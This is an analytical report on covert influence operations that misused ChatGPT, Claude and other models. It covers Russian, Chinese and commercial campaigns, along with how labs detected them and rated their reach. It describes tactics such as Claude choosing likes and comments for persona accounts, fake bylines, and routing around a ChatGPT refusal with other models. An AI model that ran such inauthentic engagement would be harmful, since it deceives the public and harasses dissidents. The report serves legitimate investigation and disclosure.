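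Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write text that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. This is plausible, particularly for people who worked mainly in Persian and posed as native English speakers. A fluent human translator could have done the same, though probably more slowly and expensively.

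OpenAI rated the articles Category Four because of the outlets that carried them. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but Johnson notes that the stories themselves often drew few comments or reactions. The operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These got few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI rated them Category Two.

OpenAI says that, of the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. If OpenAI measures reach by the Breakout Scale, this is partly true by definition, because mainstream coverage alone puts an operation in Category Four.

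OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of an influence-for-hire firm, but could not identify the firm. These operators also used ChatGPT to draft internal reports. A firm with a paying client has a reason to exaggerate its results, though the client could at least check whether an article had appeared.

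## Chinese operations: a police user's reports and a campaign on data centres

Before Dark Clark's operators had ChatGPT edit reports to a superior, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement had done the same. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that this user regularly asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. In June, OpenAI reported on two more Chinese operations. One criticised the building of AI data centres in the United States, and the other had ties to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had a stake in what it was reporting, and American politicians and investors were already blaming China for local opposition to data centres.

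### A refusal and its sequel

In mid-October 2025, the police-linked user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister and had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. Under the user's six-part outline, operators would post negative comments about Takaichi, attack her stance on immigration, exploit discontent over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings and stir up anger at American tariffs to distract from relations with China. They would also spread positive comments about Inner Mongolia. The plan included details such as having fake foreign residents email complaints to Japanese politicians.

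ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped prompting. At the end of October, the user returned and asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report followed five of the six parts, leaving out only Inner Mongolia. In it, the user claimed the operators had also asked Japanese influencers for support.

The campaign therefore seems to have gone ahead without OpenAI's help. According to CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*, the group probably prepared it with a different model. The operators may also have used no model at all, because the user had worked out the main lines of attack before asking ChatGPT.

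The refusal delayed the operators by at most about two weeks. It blocked one request to one model, and the user could make the same request to another, including an open-weight model running on a police computer, where no lab could ban them.

The account stayed open after the refusal. If OpenAI had banned the user in mid-October, it would not have seen the status report, which named a hashtag that investigators could search for. A lab that leaves a suspicious account open learns more about the operation but keeps serving it. OpenAI has not said when it noticed this user, so the delay may not have been deliberate.

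ChatGPT did edit other status reports for the user, although the campaigns in them included harassment. This is likely because a request for a plan to discredit a politician reveals its purpose, while editing an official's writing looks like office work. In a discussion that OpenAI (2026) recorded in June, Nimmo gave the example of a request for a tweet supporting a candidate, which looks nearly the same whether it comes from an ordinary voter or from somebody tied to the Chinese police. Refusals are therefore most useful against users who explain what they are doing.

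### Checking the user's claims

The user described a large organisation. According to one report, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere in China. Together, the teams supposedly ran thousands of accounts on Chinese platforms and more than 300 foreign ones, and had over 100 tactics to choose from. They used AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, and write posts and internal documents. They apparently did much of this with open-weight models on their own machines. One monthly report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images.

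OpenAI could not confirm most of this, but it searched the internet for traces of the campaigns. The hashtag from the Takaichi report, which means "right-wing symbiont", appeared in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October. The accounts posted it with memes that linked Takaichi to the far right or complained about the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farmers. Many of the accounts were also created in late October. In November, a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag appeared with the same memes. One YouTube channel used both versions for the same video, which suggests that the operators had corrected their Japanese.

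This is better evidence than OpenAI had for many of Dark Clark's claims. The Russian operators took credit for stories that anyone could have read in the news. Very few people had seen the Takaichi hashtag, so a user who only wanted to impress a superior would have had trouble finding it.

Some of the other matches are weaker, because the campaigns were probably public knowledge by the time the user mentioned them, so somebody with no part in them could have described them. The user said that the teams had built a website with personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". Those words are the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked in May 2024 to Spamouflage, the Chinese network from its first report. The user also described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese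 service had reported on such a hoax in October 2023.

One X account connects the Takaichi campaign with the harassment of dissidents. In November 2025, it posted five tweets with the hashtag. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January to Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", insulting Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user had named both as targets. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for an account to post only about these subjects.

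None of the posts that OpenAI found appeared to come from its models. Pixiv listed four of one account's five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators probably used another image tool. OpenAI learned of the campaign only because someone used ChatGPT for the campaign's paperwork.

### Few readers, but real targets

The anti-Takaichi posts had almost no audience. By late November, no video on the YouTube channel had more than four views. Tweets and Pixiv posts typically got no engagement, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI's sample was probably incomplete, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

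The user's own figures were not much better. According to one update, the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. The user also recorded a security official's remark that operators had forged documents from an American county court to try to get a platform to take something down, but had not completed the attempt. These admissions make the reports somewhat more believable, because somebody inventing successes would probably have left them out.

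In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter from its policy staff, OpenAI argued that engagement was the wrong measure and that the case showed "institutional capacity". The point about engagement is fair for harassment, since an operation can silence a critic without any audience. The user described a campaign against Hui Bo, another critic of the Chinese government on X. Operators posted abusive replies to Hui, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports against his answers. On 29 November 2025, X was restricting Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up impostor accounts instead of his own. OpenAI could not confirm that the reports had caused the restriction.

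Other claims are more serious and harder to check. The user said that operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. If true, this matters more than memes that nobody read, but it would leave no trace on social media. It also has no obvious place on the Breakout Scale, and OpenAI did not rate the case, although it rated other operations in the same report.

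The argument from capacity relies on staff numbers that come entirely from the user, and CyberScoop points out that there is evidence of only a single ChatGPT account. Police units also have reasons to exaggerate their size and activity. In 2023, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad. That supports the general picture but doesn't show whether a given province has 300 operators or 30.

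### The Data Center Bandwagon campaign

OpenAI's June report began with a cluster of accounts it named "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They prompted in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and connected through VPNs. In the recorded discussion, OpenAI's investigators added that the operators were active during Beijing office hours, when most Americans are asleep.

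The operators generated short comments and images for American readers about electricity prices. Several were about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The operators gave ChatGPT a regional newspaper's reporting on the auction and asked for comic strips. They also asked for comments arguing that data centres and AI had driven up the price and that ordinary households would pay. Fake accounts then posted the results on X alongside links to real news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centres.

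The team also targeted Chinese people abroad. It asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Teacher Li, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him, though it had written the electricity posts. Operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. Under these identities, they wrote to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in America to talk about the country's "dark side". OpenAI thought this tactic was new. It would also be hard to detect from outside, because the video would feature a real person giving their own opinions.

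Many of the operators' requests were for help with workflow. They asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also had ChatGPT do clerical jobs, such as extracting usernames, adding the start of a link to each and formatting the results for a worksheet.

In a work report they brought to ChatGPT, the operators set out a strategy for Facebook. They would build personas with believable daily lives, start with lifestyle content, use advertising to test topics and audiences, and keep backup accounts. They would also separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. This strategy required much more patience than their data centre campaign on X, where the accounts that an outside researcher later found had posted only two or three times each. The strategy may have been meant for a client, or the X accounts may not have lasted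 long enough for anyone to follow it.

It is unclear how far up the Chinese government the campaign went. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley, a blogger who writes about data centres, notes that there is no solid evidence that the central government directed it. He also cites Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who thinks a government serious about covertly shaping this debate would probably not use OpenAI's own product. But the police user, who apparently worked for the Chinese state, gave ChatGPT far more sensitive material, so this kind of carelessness is not much evidence either way. The work for provincial clients is better evidence of a government link, but OpenAI does not say whether any client ordered the posts about data centres.

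### Tech and Tariffs

OpenAI called the other cluster in the June report "Tech and Tariffs". Its operators wrote short English comments and made cartoons that portrayed American tariffs as an attempt to dominate technology. They told ChatGPT to draw only Donald Trump and to leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. They also generated posts in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. Other output included large batches of Chinese comments, some of them antisemitic.

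One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. Other prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, for instance when asking for risk assessments of protests and petitioning. The operators also asked ChatGPT to design a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" from social media. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably served the Communist Party's interests, but said it could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

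The accounts had links to another network on X. From late 2025, that network's members posted variations on a story that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data and their lives had suffered as a result.

None of these posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked the two networks by their behaviour. Accounts that posted the data-theft story also reposted Tech and Tariffs material, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that tweet were new and had few or no followers, and X suspended them without OpenAI's involvement.

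OpenAI called the data-theft claims "entirely false". Outsiders cannot verify this, because only the company can see whether somebody broke into its systems. But they can judge the accounts, and a batch of newly created accounts telling the same story is suspicious whether or not a theft took place.

OpenAI compared the episode with a 2022 campaign in which Spamouflage accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian rare earths company, over a processing plant it planned in Texas. The network later attacked two other companies that wanted to produce rare earths in North America. OpenAI argued that the targets in both cases worked in industries that China's five-year plans had singled out. This is plausible, but accounts that post about so many subjects will often touch on some Chinese policy by coincidence.

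### Ninety posts in January

Neither operation found an audience. In the OpenAI discussion, one of the company's investigators said that some of the data centre tweets had about three views, and guessed that these came from the investigator, Nimmo checking the work, and the operator confirming that the post had uploaded. OpenAI's report puts Tech and Tariffs in Category One of the Breakout Scale. CyberScoop reports ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns, and the 2 may belong to Data Center Bandwagon, whose posts OpenAI says went to several platforms.

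An outside check followed in August, after X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. According to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, Linvill searched a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement and said they were "very, very clearly connected" to the campaign in OpenAI's report.

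Linvill's search covered one hashtag, so it may have missed other posts. But its results match OpenAI's account of the campaign's reach and did not depend on OpenAI's data. X's announcement drew 3.2 million views, so many more people heard about the posts from X than saw the posts themselves.

### OpenAI's stake in the debate

OpenAI needs data centres to train and run its models, and has sought money to build them. CyberScoop observes that OpenAI is "not a neutral party". X has a similar interest because its owner, Elon Musk, also runs AI businesses that depend on data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in their construction.

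The theory that China was behind the opposition to data centres was popular before OpenAI published its report. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), published five days earlier, industry groups blamed China for waves of hostile posts but admitted they could not say how many came from there. In NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum attributes some of the opposition to "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Masley reports that O'Leary later conceded he had "no evidence" that China funded them.

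People who oppose data centres resent this. Responding to the industry groups rather than to OpenAI, Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA told Axios that companies blame "outside agitators" to dodge criticism, and called it "lazy and insulting to the communities who are raising real concerns". But a report of a real Chinese campaign, however small, gives those groups something to cite. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected it to fuel claims of foreign meddling.

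OpenAI wrote that the operators had tried to exploit "existing public concerns" and manipulate "a legitimate debate", and did not claim that China had created the opposition. Nimmo told reporters that the debate "existed already" and that many people on both sides held reasonable and sincere views. OpenAI also reported that the campaign had failed, which a company would be unlikely to emphasise if it wanted to blame Beijing for its critics.

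OpenAI's framing is more open to criticism. It wrote that the operators were "claiming" that data centres raised electricity prices, without saying whether this was true. TechSpot objects that it is, citing a Bloomberg finding that prices had risen by up to 267% in areas near data centres. The deception was about who was speaking, which is enough to make this an influence operation under OpenAI's definition. But readers could easily conclude that the argument about prices was Chinese disinformation.

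OpenAI's policy staff went further than its investigators. In the recorded discussion, the host suggested that Americans might be getting a taste of life in mainland China when they "suddenly feel confused and oppose things that might deliver life-saving cures". The investigator called this a good point, but later stressed that concerns about data centres long predated the operation.

OpenAI also chose to devote a separate report to two campaigns that almost nobody saw, and defended the choice by saying that they showed which arguments Chinese operators were testing. That may be true, but outsiders cannot tell how many equally obscure campaigns on other subjects OpenAI has banned without giving them their own reports.

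Independent evidence suggests that foreign operators have played only a small part in the opposition to data centres. Linvill told NPR in June, "We haven't found much." In WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, Dina Sadek of Graphika says that Americans lead the online conversation against data centres. Graphika had found some Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, with AI-generated images on the subject, but thought the pages might exist only to make money. The opposition in polls is also far too broad for a few hundred unread posts to explain. Walker (2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, though the article's headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, overstates a finding about 200 accounts.

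DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, compares this with the habit some on the American left had after 2016 of dismissing opponents as Russian bots. She proposes giving the data to researchers with no stake in the subject, as Twitter used to. In October 2022, Twitter shared data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. DiResta's team at Stanford and its partners found that about 84% of the 705,864 tweets had no likes. Linvill received no such data on the data centre accounts, and could check them only because Clemson had kept copies and a hashtag was visible in X's screenshots.

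## Russian-linked content writing and the reach it got

In February 2026, OpenAI described a case it named "Fish Food", in which a network linked to Russia used ChatGPT to write tweets. One of these tweets had more than 150,000 views, while some that ChatGPT wrote for the Chinese data centre campaign had about three. The same report covered "No Bell", a Russian operation in which African news sites published the articles of an invented scholar. A third Russian operation, "Stop News", ran video channels with an AI newsreader, and one channel had about 255,000 views on YouTube. All three operations used ChatGPT to write content. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that their reach came more from the accounts and publishers that carried the text than from the use of AI to write it.

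### Six tweets from one prompt

OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, which The Record describes as a pro-Kremlin media outlet. Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. At least some of the banned accounts likely originated in Russia. The users typically prompted in Russian and generated posts in several languages, including English and Spanish. Some of these posts appeared on Rybar's website and on social media accounts that carried its name. One user also made promotional videos for Rybar with Sora, OpenAI's video model.

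Posts under Rybar's own name are ordinary propaganda, but the main user also generated batches of English comments, and OpenAI found exact matches for many of them on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. In one batch of four Telegram posts, the second quoted the first and the fourth quoted the third, so different channels would have appeared to be quoting each other, although one ChatGPT user had generated all four posts. OpenAI could not confirm how the text got to these accounts, which sometimes also posted material that its models had not written. Rybar may have run the accounts itself or supplied text to other people who did.

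On at least one occasion, the user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The seventh may have gone unused, or somebody may have edited it too heavily for OpenAI to match. The most-viewed and least-viewed of the six compare as follows:

| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | over 150,000 | 57 | about 2,600 |
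| Followers of the account | over 600,000 | 827 | about 725 |
| Views per follower | about 0.25 | about 0.07 | about 3.6 |

The large account had about 725 times as many followers as the small one and got about 3.6 times as many views per follower, which together give about 2,600 times as many views. Most of the gap is therefore associated with the number of followers. At the small account's rate of views per follower, the large account's tweet would still have had about 41,000 views.

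The remaining factor of 3.6 could have many causes, such as reposts, X's recommendations, the time of posting or differences in wording among the six tweets. Comparing the best with the worst also tends to exaggerate the effect of luck. The follower counts date from 26 January 2026 and may have been different when the accounts posted the tweets.

OpenAI concluded that an account's follower count was more likely to have determined a tweet's views than "the AI nature of the content". The six tweets can't really test the part about AI, because a model wrote all of them, so AI authorship can't explain why one did better than another. The ratios in the table would be the same whether AI-written tweets got half or twice as many views as human-written ones on every account.

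To find out, a researcher would have to compare the AI tweets with human-written ones from the same accounts, ideally on similar subjects and at similar times. OpenAI did not do this. The comparison might be possible, because these accounts seem to have posted other material too, but the researcher would first have to establish that a person wrote it rather than another company's model.

The six tweets show that AI text is not enough to get an audience, since an account with few followers posted them and hardly anyone saw them. The model may still have helped in a way that view counts don't measure, by letting one Russian-speaking user supply English posts to a whole set of accounts. That work would otherwise have needed a translator or several writers.

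### Rybar's price list

The same user asked ChatGPT to translate into English a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. The services included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid publications in French-language media, and a network of amplifiers. If Rybar had such a network, it might explain how one user's tweets appeared on six accounts, though OpenAI does not make this connection.

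The user also had ChatGPT edit a proposal, apparently for an election interference team in Africa. The team would recruit local agents and organise large events. In other prompts, the user discussed an information campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo, asked about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and sketched options for Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000, more than twice the yearly rate for the Social Design Agency's proposed institute in Haifa.

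These documents are evidence of what somebody hoped to sell. OpenAI could not find matching activity on the ground in Africa, and it doesn't report that any client paid. But the documents suggest what the user thought a client would value. Much of the offer consisted of things a language model cannot supply, such as local agents, events and newspaper space, and the writing was probably one of the cheaper parts.

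Fish Food made more modest use of ChatGPT to promote REST Media, a news outlet that open-source researchers have linked to Rybar. In August 2025, the user gave ChatGPT a REST article that accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova, and asked it to write comments about the article. Three Telegram channels then posted three of the comments with links to the article. OpenAI saw no mainstream news outlet amplify Fish Food's content, and rated the operation at the top end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

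### A scholar from Bergen

The operators behind No Bell got their content into newspapers, but not through their own social media following. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the company removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages from this network, which came from Russia and targeted audiences in sub-Saharan Africa. Meta also shared its findings with OpenAI, the reverse of the Burke Institute case. OpenAI followed the lead to a single ChatGPT account, likely in Russia.

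That account's user wrote mainly in English but sometimes pasted in instructions in Russian, attributed to a manager, with edits and detailed feedback on the articles. A person was therefore still editing at least some of what the model wrote. The user also told ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to leave out em-dashes. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user explained that it was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. OpenAI named the operation after this article.

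The Facebook Pages posed as local news outlets. One of them, "Kenya Watchtower", had previously been called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably acquired it from a supplier. For some of the artwork, the user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to give to Google's Gemini, and once had ChatGPT modify an image that Gemini seemed to have made. The modified image became the banner of another Page about Kenya, and neither OpenAI nor Google alone would have seen all the work on it.

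OpenAI reported that one Page had about 3,000 followers and that three new Pages had almost none. Meta, which could count the whole network, put the total at about 30,000. The operators had spent around $7,000 on advertising, or roughly 23 cents per follower, compared with at least $16 for the Burke Institute. The low figure may overstate how well the advertising worked, because a Page bought from a supplier can come with followers who signed up for something else. According to Meta, the network mainly shared authentic news articles and channels that already suited its message.

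The operators had more success with "Dr Manuel Godsin". Godsin's author biographies mentioned a PhD from the University of Bergen and a post at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in Bergen's library or Norway's national research database. A photograph published as Godsin's also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

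Code for Africa, a data journalism organisation, looked further into Godsin's background and described the results in *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026). The article appeared in Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper that had itself run Godsin's articles and took them down after the organisation got in touch. The University of Oslo, where Godsin supposedly took a master's degree in International Crisis Management, said it offered no such programme and could find no such student. An email to the research centre bounced. According to its website, the centre dated from 2022, but the domain was registered only in 2025. None of these checks required a company's private data, and an editor could have made most of them before publishing.

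### How Godsin got into print

OpenAI found Godsin's byline on 53 articles. Code for Africa confirmed 42 of them. At least 27 websites in eight African countries had published those 42 articles a total of 77 times. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, cites slightly lower figures from Code for Africa, with 38 articles published 73 times.

These totals overstate how widely Godsin was accepted. Sites associated with one South African group, Independent Media, accounted for 45 of the 77 publications. MSN, Microsoft's news portal, carried at least nine of the articles, all supplied by Independent Media through a partner programme. One receptive publisher could therefore account for much of the apparent spread. Acceptance by the group is also weak evidence of the articles' quality, since Code for Africa had reported in 2022 that the group's titles ran articles by another invented journalist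 75 times.

Payment may also have helped get articles published. The South African, a news site, labelled its Godsin article as partner content and published it under its campaign manager's name. After Code for Africa's investigation, the site removed the article and promised "much tighter control over paid content". Meta also cites outside reports that Russian entities paid to place articles in African outlets such as Pulse Live Kenya. In leaked accounts that Forbidden Stories examined, a Russian network paid an intermediary $1,200 a month to deal with online newspapers and influencers in South Africa. Nothing connects those payments to Godsin, but they show that such access was for sale. If an outlet was paid to publish an article, its publication is weak evidence that the text was convincing.

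One of the articles did spread well beyond the site that first ran it. On 25 September 2025, two Independent Media newspapers published Godsin's claim that the United States was secretly giving aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. The Sunday Independent retracted it eight days later. But the African Diaspora News Channel, a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers, had made a video about the story, and users of a large Nigerian forum shared the video. The video's makers may well have trusted the story because it came from a newspaper.

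It is less clear how much of this was due to AI. Vanguard's article presents ChatGPT as the source of Godsin's output, but OpenAI refers to articles "either generated by the operation or published under the Godsin byline", and doesn't say how many of the 53 its model wrote. The byline is also older than the rest of the network. Meta dates the operation to August 2025, but Code for Africa mentions a Godsin article on the Central African Republic from September 2024, so somebody could get Godsin published almost a year earlier.

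Russian operators were using invented authors in Africa before ChatGPT existed. *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026), a Meta-supported study by the social media analysis firm Graphika and Code for Africa, identified 44 invented reporters and experts active between 2021 and 2026. It rated 38 of them, with high confidence, as fabricated, and found their work or quotations on 138 websites. One such persona, described in Al Jazeera's *The ‘ghost reporters’ writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa*, used photographs of a teacher and football referee who had died in 2020. Outlets in more than a dozen African countries published its articles.

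Godsin may have been unusually productive, with 77 publications. Graphika found 658 web addresses for its 44 personas, or about 15 each. AI could have contributed, but Independent Media explains the difference at least as well, because Godsin's total drops to 32 without its sites. The two counts also cover different things, since Graphika's includes social media posts and quotations.

OpenAI rated No Bell at the low end of Category Four because African news sites had carried some of its articles.

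### Stop News and its supposed partners

OpenAI first reported on Stop News, a Russian operation, in October 2024. It appeared to be the work of a marketing company that also used ChatGPT for commercial advertising, including ads for unlicensed online gambling. The operation ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI rated it Category Three, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with UK-based websites.

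VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later investigated these partnerships. VIGINUM published its work in June 2025 in a joint report with the British Foreign Office and the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). EEAS's *African initiative* (2025) describes the report as exposing African Initiative, a Russian news agency active in Africa. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), the research showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had "exploited technical flaws on these external sites" to add their own content without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered its rating to Category Two.

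The operators' claim was false, but their material really was on the other websites, so an analyst who checked would have found what looked like confirmation. Nobody could learn from ChatGPT's records or from the published pages alone whether the websites had agreed. OpenAI published and explained its correction, but this came a year after the original rating, and anyone who relied on the rating in the meantime would have thought the operation more successful than it was.

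By then, the operators had returned to ChatGPT. They pasted in long Russian texts, asked for video scripts, and had the model translate the scripts into French and add descriptions and hashtags. In the most elaborate cases, they split a script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each, apparently to use with another company's model. OpenAI matched the images in one TikTok video to these prompts but could not tell which service had generated the images. The video's caption used *ces* where French requires *ses*, which sounds the same. ChatGPT's translation was correct, so a person or software had probably transcribed the caption from the audio, and nobody with good French had checked it.

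They also asked for far fewer images than in 2024. OpenAI could not tell from its own data whether they had stopped using AI images or switched to another provider. But VIGINUM, which examined what the operators published, found that their use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI reported on them. Public exposure may therefore have changed how the operators worked, though it didn't stop them.

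The videos had mixed results. A YouTube channel and a TikTok channel with an AI newsreader had about 1,900 followers each, while the main X account had 172. The YouTube channel averaged about 5,100 views per video, or 2.7 per follower, roughly ten times the rate for the most-viewed Fish Food tweet. OpenAI saw no sign that people shared the videos or that the media cited them.

These figures complicate the explanation that views depend on followers. The TikTok account's most-viewed video had 63,300 views, more than 700 times as many as its least-viewed, which had 87. OpenAI gives a range of 126 to 37,000 views for the YouTube channel, a nearly 300-fold difference. The channels presumably gained followers over time, but hardly enough to explain these gaps. Both services recommend videos to people who don't follow the channel, so their views may depend less on followers than views on X do. Operators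 can also buy views. Still, if one account's results can vary this much, six tweets from six accounts are weak evidence of how much followers matter.

### What the ratings rank

The Breakout Scale does not rank the three operations in the order of their known view counts. Stop News is in Category Two despite 255,000 views on YouTube alone. It shares the category with a Chinese operation from the same OpenAI report, whose posts about the Philippines and Hong Kong often got replies only from the operators' own accounts. Fish Food ranks below No Bell, even though Fish Food had a tweet with over 150,000 views and dozens of posts on popular channels, while a Godsin article on a minor news site may have had only a few hundred readers.

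As the Orania story shows, ranking a newspaper article above a popular tweet makes some sense, because people may repeat what they read in a newspaper. But the category doesn't measure audience size or show whether the operation would have done worse without AI.

A rating is also only as reliable as the evidence that the operation reached a higher category. In No Bell, the outlets provided much of that evidence by retracting or removing the articles. For Stop News, OpenAI had relied on partnerships that the operators had staged. The press coverage and official denials behind Dark Clark's Category Five rating would have been harder to fake.

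Paid articles are harder to rate, because the outlet agreed to publish them but may not have cared what they said. OpenAI rated No Bell Category Four because the articles appeared, without establishing how the operators got them accepted. If the operators bought most of the placements, the rating would be technically correct but would mainly show that they had money to spend.

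## Influence for hire: cases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Rybar's user had a price list, but OpenAI did not report that anyone had bought from it. Other operators already run influence operations for paying clients, often alongside ordinary marketing work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have exposed several of them since 2025 and sometimes named the firm, but they did not name a paying client in any of these commercial cases.

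Firms use models for many of the same tasks as state teams. They also often have to build up accounts for a new client, because they don't start with an audience as a state broadcaster does, and they have to convince the client that the campaign is working. Some firms therefore used models to run large sets of accounts, and some used them to write sales pitches or build software that counted views.

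### A hundred accounts run through Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operation with more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X. Anthropic called it "influence-as-a-service" because it appeared to serve clients in several countries. Claude both wrote text and chose what the accounts should do. In OpenAI's first cases, from 2024, operators had mostly asked a model for text and decided how to use it themselves.

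Each account had a persona with its own political alignment. The operator stored the personas in JSON, a format that software can easily read and update. According to The Hacker News (2025), the records covered each persona's attributes, its past engagement and the themes it was supposed to promote. This helped keep the persona consistent over time and across the two platforms.

When a real user posted something, Claude weighed the post against the persona's political aims and decided whether the account should comment, like, share or ignore it. Ignoring some posts probably helped the accounts avoid looking automated. If the account was to comment, Claude wrote the text in the persona's voice and native language. It also wrote prompts for two image-generation tools and evaluated the resulting pictures. The operator instructed the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm when accused of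 being bots.

Russian government operators had already used an "AI-enhanced" bot farm of 968 accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024). Anthropic found it "especially novel" that in its own case the model made the decisions about engagement.

The Hacker News lists at least four campaigns. The accounts praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business while criticising European regulation. They talked to Europeans about energy security and to Iranians about cultural identity. They also supported Albanian figures, attacked opposition politicians in an unnamed European country, and promoted development projects and politicians in Kenya. Anthropic thought the themes were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm that a state was behind any of them.

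Anthropic says the operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of authentic accounts. A fake account can engage with a stranger just by liking a post, so this figure doesn't show how large the operation's audience was. Anthropic does not say how many people replied or followed the accounts back. None of the content went viral, but the operator preferred moderate opinions and long-term contact to virality.

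Anthropic found the operation by searching its own records with Clio, a research tool that finds patterns in large volumes of conversations, and with classifiers that flag potentially harmful requests. When an operator relies on a model for every like and comment, the lab has a long record of that activity.

### Three sellers in Anthropic's 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence cases, at least two of them commercial. In one, Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different countries. The network published at least 8,913 articles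 in about 20 languages under fake bylines.

Because the politics shifted, Anthropic concluded that the agency served whoever was paying. The best evidence of a client is the coverage of the Democratic Republic of Congo. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo's conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and their coverage usually supported the Congolese government. But only 318 articles, less than 4% of the total, were about Congo, and Anthropic found no evidence that a government had directed them. The agency also designed the articles to improve the sites' search rankings. Much of the output may therefore have been filler to make the sites look established, rather than work a client had ordered.

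The second firm was BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to what its operator called a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem" for Malaysia. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards that managed about a thousand fake X accounts. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. It included a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which republished Russian and Chinese state media without crediting them. The operator also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

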